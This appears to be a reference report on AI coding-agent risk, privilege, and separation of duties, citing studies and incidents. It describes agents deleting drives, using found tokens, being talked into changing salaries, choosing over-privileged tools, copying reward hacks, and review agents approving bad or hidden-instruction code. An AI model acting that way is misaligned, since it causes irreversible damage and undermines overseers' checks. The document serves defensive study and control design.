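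In December 2025 a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, known only as Tassos M, asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to sort through some files. According to reports relayed by ICAEW, the agent deleted everything on a hard drive. Tassos M accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the best measurements of how much skill helps, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task, based on how precisely they gave instructions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user met their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.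 When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

The figures on trouble are the most relevant to safety because someone has to notice and repair an agent's mistakes. Skill should therefore reduce lasting damage as well as the number of mishaps. A similar belief in experience would explain why Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, though the company denies having this rule.

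But the study measured success, not harm, and an agent can successfully do something destructive. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

The ratings also don't match seniority. In Anthropic's example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. High-privilege users will often be beginners in this sense, since nobody is an expert in every system an administrator's account can change.

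Experts also give the agent more to do. Each expert prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice prompt. An expert may give better instructions, but the agent does more before it next needs the expert's input.

### Approval fatigue

Being able to judge a command helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic says approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

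A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the lower approval rate for the plans Claude presents before starting work, 39% of which users reject. This suggests that people think about some of what they're asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

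Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

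To test people's attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

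The published results don't separate testers by skill or access. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, so many of the testers who approved one probably hadn't read it properly. If so, the main problem was inattention, and an expert who had stopped reading would do no better than a novice.

The study may underestimate careful engineers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command went wrong. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

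Human review also added very little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and because people choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

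This is consistent with psychological research on attention. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes experiments by Norman Mackworth from 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for a rare signal became much worse at spotting it within half an hour. The essay also cites a 2026 paper, *Habituation at the Gate*, on more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on the code fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers presumably knew how to read code, so skill doesn't seem to prevent people from reviewing less carefully over time.

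### What experienced users do differently

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. These findings come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. The figures below come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

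| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which everything is approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical and writes in its heading for the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

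Anthropic's later study of expertise found that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, new users would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions and experienced users in about 31%, so experienced users would still go through most sessions without interrupting.

Most of these interruptions may have had nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't count those separately.

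Interrupting also works better against slow failures than fast ones. It can stop an agent that is gradually rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it would have been little use at PocketOS, where the deletion took about nine seconds. A high-privilege user who replaces approval with interruption may therefore give up the only check before a fast, irreversible action, although approval fatigue may already have made that check much less useful.

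The study can't show whether high-privilege users supervise their agents better, because it measures experience by the number of sessions. By that measure, a hobbyist with 750 sessions who has never worked on a live system is more experienced than a head of infrastructure in their first week with Claude Code.

The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted agents from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval at the time unless users changed the settings, and some may simply have taken a while to do so.

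Evidence from Anthropic's staff is more relevant, since some of them have very broad access. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. Simon Willison later asked two Anthropic employees how the company runs Claude Code safely, and they replied that almost everyone there uses auto mode, so people who know a great deal about agents have also stopped approving each command.

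Auto mode has stopped some serious mistakes at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which programs run on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic doesn't say how skilled these employees were. But an agent with only a clerk's access could not have done either, however badly the clerk supervised it.

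### Would expertise have protected the tricked employee?

An Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a harmful prompt, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how Claude responds to that prompt, not what proportion of employees would fall for the trick.

Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them, though an expert who read the prompt closely might have noticed the harmful request. But expertise could also have made things worse. Anthropic says its average Claude Code user installs software from untrusted sources several times a week, so another set of instructions to run wouldn't seem strange. A clerk might find the same request odd enough to ask about, and may have no cloud credentials to lose.

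Training people to recognise such requests might help a bit, but the size of the loss would depend on what the stolen credentials gave access to.

### How large the difference in skill would have to be

Ordinary users' lower skill probably makes their sessions more likely to go wrong. At the invented company, however, a clerk's session would have to be 2,000 times as likely to go wrong as an administrator's for the two to have the same expected loss.

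Approving commands carefully is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Suppose a clerk and an administrator have agents that propose dangerous commands equally often, and the clerk approves all of them. The administrator would have to catch 99.95% of the dangerous commands to be 2,000 times safer than the clerk. An administrator who caught 90%, far more than the testers did, would be ten times safer.

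An administrator can also give clearer instructions, choose a better tool and keep the agent away from live systems, and these advantages multiply. If each of the three made a session five times safer, and careful review made it another ten times safer, the session would be 1,250 times safer overall. That isn't far short of 2,000, so skill could matter a lot if administrators did all of these things well. But the measured differences between novices and experts are mostly factors of two to four, and they are differences in success rather than safety.

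Across the whole company, the break-even point comes sooner because there are 90 times as many ordinary staff as administrators. The two groups' total losses would be equal if ordinary staff's sessions were about 110 times as likely to go wrong as they are in the example and nothing else changed. That is still a large increase to attribute to a difference in skill. Lower skill is a better reason to think ordinary users might have more mishaps than to think they cause more damage.

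All of this assumes that a clerk's agent has no more access than the clerk. If it has more, there is much stronger reason to worry about ordinary users.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user, who induces it to misuse that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

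Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would put debugging information. The compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory. Tymshare had therefore given it permission to write to that directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

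One customer told the compiler to write its debugging information to the billing file. Customers couldn't write to that file themselves, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions rather than the customer's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's files on the customer's behalf, and to Tymshare's files on Tymshare's behalf. Its requests to open a file didn't specify which authority it was using.

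Hardy considers having the compiler reject any file in the system directory, and finds two problems. The directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, so they couldn't have put it on a list. Someone might also have a legitimate reason to put debugging output there. A company that writes its agent a list of forbidden actions has much the same problem, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on who asked for it.

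Hardy concluded that systems need "capabilities", which combine the name of a resource with the permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and couldn't have done so without having one. According to EPFL's summary of the problem, capability systems protect against it, while systems that rely on lists of who may access each file do not.

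An AI agent is in one respect easier to confuse than a compiler, because it accepts requests in ordinary language. Hardy's customer had to supply exactly the right file name in the right place, but someone who gets a refusal from an agent can rephrase the request, invent a reason or claim to be somebody else.

### ServiceNow's HR agent

In a 2025 internal security test at ServiceNow, which makes software for handling requests inside companies, the company's own staff talked an agent for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) attributes the story to an interview with ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, in Analytics India Magazine.

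The agent could use a function that wrote to the database of salaries. It wasn't supposed to, but nothing prevented it from doing so when someone asked in the right way. (Cross's summary of the article describes the agent as having *read* access to salary records, but that alone couldn't have produced the changes.)

This looks like a confused deputy, although Cross doesn't say what access the testers had. If they could already change salaries themselves, the agent only gave them another way to do it, and the problem was that it went beyond its intended job. If they couldn't, the agent gave them a power they lacked. The second possibility seems more likely, since the result would hardly be interesting if the testers could already change salaries.

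It was also a test in which the testers deliberately tried to manipulate the agent, and they presumably knew more about how to do this than most employees. But an employee would have an obvious motive to try, and could learn a successful wording from a colleague without understanding why it worked.

If any employee could have done the same, counting the people with permission to edit salaries would have badly underestimated the risk. Only a handful of HR managers might have had that permission, but every employee could have changed salaries by messaging the agent, which would have made them all high-privilege users for this function.

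Software bugs can add another route. In October 2025 the security firm AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow's agent software with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop reports that on 30 October ServiceNow deployed a fix to most of the systems it hosts, and that the company had no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

More companies may face this problem as they share agents between employees. Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, points out that an agent may work for several people with different permissions and may create another agent to do part of the job. He argues in an interview that companies should trust an agent less than the person using it (Zorz, 2026, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). Immuta would benefit if companies took this advice, but the ServiceNow test supports it.

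### An agent with nobody at the keyboard

Anthropic's incident-response agent is a harder case. After its model upgrade, it asked a second agent to write a fix before any human had joined the incident, although a person later reviewed the code.

According to Clinton, Anthropic later read the agent's reasoning. The agent had noted that it had finished its task and that the human wasn't there, and then considered fixing the problem itself.

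The second agent can also be seen as a deputy, since it could write code and the first agent could not, but it doesn't seem to have been confused. Its job was to write code when somebody in Slack asked, and it couldn't put the code into production without a human review. The request was unexpected but within what the second agent was supposed to do.

The danger here depended on each agent's access and the review between the two agents, so no person's own access would have been a useful measure of it. The agents could have done the same things whether the engineer on call had full control of production or very little.

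The review doesn't guarantee safety, because people can tire of reviewing agents' code just as they tire of permission prompts. But one proposed fix during an incident is easier to examine than the fiftieth command of the afternoon. Clinton says agents now regularly ask each other for help in Anthropic's incident response, with people monitoring them, so the number of requests may grow.

By July 2026, an internal version of Claude Tag, a shared agent that colleagues can call on in Slack, was writing more than half of the code Anthropic submitted for review. Clinton says Anthropic can run it safely mainly because it works on temporary machines, separate from the company's production keys and accounts, and a human reviews the code before anyone merges it. A list of employees with powerful accounts would not include this agent, even though it may affect more code than any single engineer.

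### Whose access to count

The damage an agent can do depends on the access it actually uses, which may or may not be its operator's.

| How the agent gets access | Whose access limits the damage | Who could cause a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own login | The operator's, plus any other credentials the agent can find | The operator, or someone who can plant instructions in what the agent reads |
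| A delegated token | The token's, normally no more than the operator's | The same people |
| A shared agent with a service account | The agent's | Everyone who can instruct it, or plant instructions in what it reads |
| An agent running unattended | The agent's, plus what it can get other agents to do | Anyone who can influence its inputs, or nobody but the agent |

Most coding agents on engineers' computers belong in the first row, so the worry about high-privilege users applies to them fairly directly. The row has to include other credentials because an agent may use ones it wasn't given for the task, as the PocketOS agent did with a token.

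The arrangement in the third row can also make an administrator *less* dangerous. If a shared agent that answers questions about holiday allowance has no access to servers, an administrator can't use it to delete one. Some shared agents check what each person may do before acting on a request. If the check works, the requester's permissions limit the damage again, and the ServiceNow test would have failed for anyone who couldn't already change salaries.

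A shared agent could easily change the answer at the invented company. Suppose it had an administrator's access, with the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a mishap per session as before and an average cost of $20 million per mishap. If ordinary staff used it for just 10,000 of their 180,000 sessions a year, about one in 18, those sessions would have the same expected loss as all the administrators' own sessions, even if nobody was unskilled or malicious.

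A shared agent with more modest access would be much less of a problem. If its average mishap cost $500,000, like a developer's, the expected loss would be $900,000 a year even if ordinary staff used it for all their sessions. That is far more than their $18,000 in the original example, but less than half of the administrators' $2 million.

Ordinary users are probably the greater danger only where a company has given them a powerful agent to share. Such agents may be rare, or companies may have many without realising it. ServiceNow found its problem because it looked for one. A company that checks only its employees' permissions could easily miss the same problem.

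## What does separation of duties require when agents do the work?

Separation of duties limits high-privilege users without removing their access, by requiring a second person for the most damaging actions. Computer systems usually enforce this by requiring two different accounts, but someone with two agents may now control three accounts, their own and one for each agent, and could meet that requirement alone.

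### From two keys to commercial records

Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys. Once different people hold them, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

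Requiring two keys adds little protection if they are kept together. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs as well as people to be responsible for the keys, which leaves open what happens when one person controls both programs.

In 1987, Clark and Wilson treated separation of duties as one of two main defences against fraud and error in commercial systems. The other was the well-formed transaction, which lets people change data only through programs that keep the records consistent with each other. Such a program can check that an invoice matches an order, but not that the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to handle the order, the delivery and the payment, so that several people would have to collude to create a false record.

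This is a problem for a company that replaces all those people with agents. An agent that compares the invoice with the delivery record is only checking one record against another, so somebody may still need to look in the warehouse to confirm that the goods arrived.

### The formal version

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, gave the rule a precise form. Take a task that needs *n* permissions, and choose a number *k* that is at least 2 and at most *n*. The system is safe if no group of fewer than *k* users together holds all *n* permissions. If *P(u)* is the set of permissions that user *u* holds, this means that for every choice of *k* − 1 users,

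*P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}*

In their example, buying goods takes four permissions: placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorising the payment. The company wants at least three people involved, so *n* is 4 and *k* is 3. One employee can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, and another can place orders and record invoices. Together they hold all four permissions, so the system breaks the rule.

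Checking the rule is easy when *k* is 2, because a program can look at one user at a time, which takes 1,000 checks for a company with 1,000 users. Checking every pair of users for *k* = 3 would take 499,500 checks, and checking every group of three for *k* = 4 would take about 166 million. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. This seldom matters in practice, since most such rules require two people.

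### Fixed roles or a record of each transaction

A company can enforce separation of duties by fixing roles in advance so that nobody holds all the permissions. It can also give people overlapping permissions and check who did what in each transaction.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, prefers the second approach and illustrates it with the steps for issuing a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Any clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others. Each voucher carries a record of who performed each step, so the system can refuse to let Tom issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared. A supervisor can also stand in for a clerk over lunch, as long as they don't then approve the same voucher.

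Separating duties by role can fail when someone changes roles. In a hypothetical example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders some goods, and the company then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now authorise payment for his own order. The company could catch this by checking a record of the transaction.

Some systems instead let a person hold two conflicting roles but not use both in one session. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't separate duties, because the person can finish one session and start another. The weakness matters more with agents, since an engineer can run two sessions at once, one to write code and one to approve it.

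Checking each transaction depends on knowing who acted. Sandhu wanted systems to record identities "with guaranteed correctness", and agents make this harder. If Tom's agent uses Tom's login, the record attributes everything to Tom. That makes it harder to find out what happened but doesn't weaken separation of duties. If the agent has its own account, the record is more accurate, but Tom and his agent now look like two parties, which can weaken separation of duties unless the system also records whose agent it is.

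### Alice and the review agent

Suppose a change to a company's live software requires three permissions: to write it, to approve it and to deploy it. The company wants at least two people involved, so *n* is 3 and *k* is 2. Alice, an engineer, has a coding agent with its own account. She has also set up a second agent to review code.

| Account | Permissions | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Write, deploy | Alice |
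| Review agent | Approve | Alice |

Alice controls both the coding agent and the review agent. The coding agent writes a change, the review agent approves it, and the coding agent deploys it. No other person takes part in the decision. A check of fixed roles still finds nothing wrong, because no account holds all three permissions. The record of the transaction also shows two different accounts.

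Alice needn't be dishonest. She may have set up the review agent because her colleagues were slow to review her code, and told it to approve anything that passes the tests. People who cheat with a second account, as some of the saboteurs in the Secret Service study did, know they are cheating, but someone who uses an agent can break the rule while believing that a review took place.

There are other ways to satisfy the system without a real second party:

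- An agent could start another agent under a new account and have it supply the missing approval.
- It could find a colleague's credential and approve the change as that colleague, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.
- An administrator's agent could grant itself the missing permission, use it, and remove it again.
- Alice's agent could write the summary that a human reviewer reads instead of the code. A second person would then take part, but with very little chance of noticing a problem.

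### A rule about people instead of accounts

The formal definition works well if "user" means a person and includes everything that person can get other accounts to do. This reference's own restatement, which is not a standard definition, is:

*No group of fewer than* k *people may be able to command accounts that together hold all* n *permissions.*

People can command an account if they hold its credential, if its agent will carry out their instructions, or if they can edit the agent's standing instructions, code or settings. They can also command it if they can give themselves any of these powers. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly explained that finding out whether a user called O'Hara could read a file requires checking whether O'Hara can change who may read it, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that, and so on.

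Alice can ask Bob to approve her change, but she doesn't command his account, because he can review the change and refuse. An agent that approves whatever it receives doesn't provide this protection. Cases in between will be difficult to judge, such as an agent that usually refuses bad requests but gives in to clever wording.

Sandhu came close to this rule in 1990, when considering programs that would prepare, approve and issue cheques automatically. One proposal was to combine the three steps in a single program and forbid its programmer from using it in production. Sandhu wanted to keep three separate programs and prevent any one programmer from modifying all of them. An agent's standing instructions serve much the same purpose as the code of those programs, so the same restriction should apply to anyone who can edit them.

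Alice's arrangement fails the restated rule because she can command both agents. It would pass if Bob controlled the review agent and Alice couldn't change its instructions. But somebody probably administers the platform both agents run on. If that administrator can edit both sets of instructions, one person can again write, approve and deploy a change. The company could fix this by requiring a second person to approve any change to the review agent's settings.

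This rule is harder to check than the original. A company can get a list of permissions from its accounts, but it may have no list of who can edit each agent's instructions. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

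Suppose 40 engineers can each write code and instruct a shared agent that can approve and deploy it. No account holds all three permissions, so the system passes the usual check. It fails the restated rule for every one of the 40 engineers, because each can write a change and tell the agent to approve and deploy it.

Counting accounts can also produce false alarms. If Alice asks the shared agent to write a change, and Bob reads it and asks the same agent to approve it, two people have taken part. A system that requires two accounts would count only one and reject a valid review.

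Recording the person behind each request would solve both problems. The shared agent could then refuse to approve a change for whoever wrote or requested it. The check needs to happen outside the model, using the identity from the login system, because otherwise Alice could tell the agent that she was Bob.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer never counts as a person under the restated rule. If Bob controls the review agent, it applies a policy he chose in advance, which is weaker agreement than Bob reading and approving the change himself. The agent's review still makes it harder for Alice to deliberately push through a harmful change, although she might succeed by hiding instructions to the reviewer in her code.

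Separation of duties is also meant to catch honest mistakes, and for this it matters how often the reviewer misses the same things as the writer. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious flaw and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If the misses are independent of what the writer gets wrong, one change in 500 goes live with a flaw. If the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots and misses half of them, it is one in 100. (These figures are invented.)

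Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

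This weakens review, because a model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so models' mistakes may overlap more or less now.

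Some of this agreement isn't surprising. The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting, but exam questions often have one that is especially tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, including how it treats question difficulty. People are drawn to the same wrong answers too, so the figures don't show that two models are less independent than two engineers from the same team. Kim and colleagues cite a direct comparison on creative tasks, in which models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

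The correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) look even more alarming but are harder to interpret. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study measures error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. A high correlation here is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike.

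### Do they favour their own work?

A reviewer might also be too lenient towards its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by asking models to judge whether code for 177 programming problems would pass particular tests. The researchers could check the answers by running the tests. For code that failed, they divided how often a model wrongly passed its own code by how often it wrongly passed code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

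| Judge | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5, the most accurate judge, had by far the highest ratio. Its ratio of 20 doesn't show how often it passed its own bad code, because 20 could be 20% divided by 1% or 2% divided by 0.1%. On a separate test of whether answers followed simple instructions, the ratios were 1.5 or less. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias on that test but didn't remove it.

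GPT-5's ratio may also reflect problem difficulty rather than favouritism. GPT-5 presumably failed on problems it found hard, where it would struggle to judge any code, while many of the other models' failures were on problems it could solve easily. Pombal and colleagues report that favouritism remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table aren't adjusted for it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest that question difficulty explains most of the apparent self-preference in LLM judges. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and asked it to choose between its own answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often still chose the wrong answer, which can't be self-preference. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias across four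 earlier experimental designs, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The effect vanished in the smallest Qwen models, but about half of it remained in one with 32 billion parameters, so more capable models may still favour their own answers somewhat.

A reviewer that passes its own bad code because it can't see the flaw does Alice's team as much harm as one that passes it out of favouritism. The remedy depends on the cause, though, since hiding who wrote the code might cure favouritism but wouldn't cure a blind spot. Switching to another company's model should help with both, though perhaps less than hoped. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

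### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Even agents that normally follow the rules may break them when they see others do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

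When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

The jump from 7% to 94% somewhat overstates the teammate's effect, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. In a later experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat still had a large effect, raising the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

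Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesirable behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents that used a message board. There is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. But agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so it's unclear how much they influenced each other.

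Two agents with different owners may not be independent if they read the same record. A bad approval can also do more damage than the change it lets through, because other agents may treat it as a precedent. Vaid tested this on agents that write code. Reviewers that can see earlier approvals might be vulnerable too, so it seems sensible to hide those approvals from them.

### The case for AI review

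Vaid's study also contains some of the best evidence for AI reviewers. In one experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the workers read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could recognise cheating even though it often cheated when doing the work itself. This suggests that a model can be good at catching violations it knows are wrong, but much worse at catching mistakes it doesn't recognise as mistakes.

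Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. After seeing a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 of 172 workers cheated too. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might help, but Vaid didn't test it. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no label showing that the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

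A reviewer that approves one cheat in 172 has about a 95% chance of approving at least one in 500 attempts, so in a busy company it will eventually approve one. That is a reason to let people reverse an approval and tell the other agents it was reversed. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

A human reviewer may be much worse than an AI one. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, a classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. An AI reviewer can read every change as soon as an agent writes it, and its hundredth review of the day needn't be any less careful than its first. Sandhu hoped in 1990 that computers would bring "ever vigilant" controls to work that had relied on employees' attention, and AI reviewers partly provide them. A colleague also can't intimidate an AI reviewer the way one saboteur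 intimidated the keeper of the backup tapes, although anyone who controls its instructions can switch it off.

AI reviewers can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. Unnecessary objections are usually safer than mistaken approvals, but if there are too many, engineers will start overriding the reviewer without reading them.

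Alice's team would probably do best with both kinds of reviewer. An AI reviewer that Bob controls, preferably running another company's model, could read every change. Bob could then review the few changes that might do lasting damage, reading the code itself rather than a summary by Alice's agent. His approval would be the one that satisfies the two-person rule, and he would be much more likely to pay attention to five changes a day than to 200.

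## Which technical limits keep an agent below its user's access?

Two-person rules cover only the most damaging actions, and an agent may take hundreds of others that nobody checks. The harm those can do depends on the agent's access, which doesn't have to match its operator's. A company can base the agent's permissions on each task, make access expire, keep credentials where the agent can't reach them, or remove dangerous actions from the agent's tools.

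### Agents don't limit themselves

These limits would matter less if agents chose the least powerful way to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. Each had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three had broader access, made larger changes or bypassed safeguards. In one scenario, the agent had to record that an employee had a new manager. It could use the normal HR system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

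Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios, even though they still had an ordinary tool left to try. The worst, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The study predates the current leading models, which may do better.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two ordinary tools in 35. This is bad for administrators, who often turn to an agent because something is already failing.

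The 30% figure also leaves out some avoidable cases, because it doesn't count high-privilege tools that an agent uses after trying each ordinary tool once. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and counted both premature use and any use of these tools. Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool too early in 18% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87%. Retrying an ordinary tool would always have worked, but the agent couldn't have known that, and a person might also use the administrator's tools after three errors.

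General safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from choosing tools with more access than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tried a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing low-privilege tools for legitimate ones appear to be separate skills.

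### Permissions computed from the task

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes a system that decides what an agent may do before it starts. The agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. **A role ceiling.** The operator's department must be allowed to have the permission at all.
2. **A task classifier.** A small language model reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs. Riskier permissions require more confidence.
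3. **Forbidden combinations.** Fixed rules remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites.

If an engineer asks an agent to summarize some documents, the agent might get permission only to read documents, even though the engineer can also change code. Instructions hidden in one of the documents then could not make the agent change code, because it would have no credential to do so.

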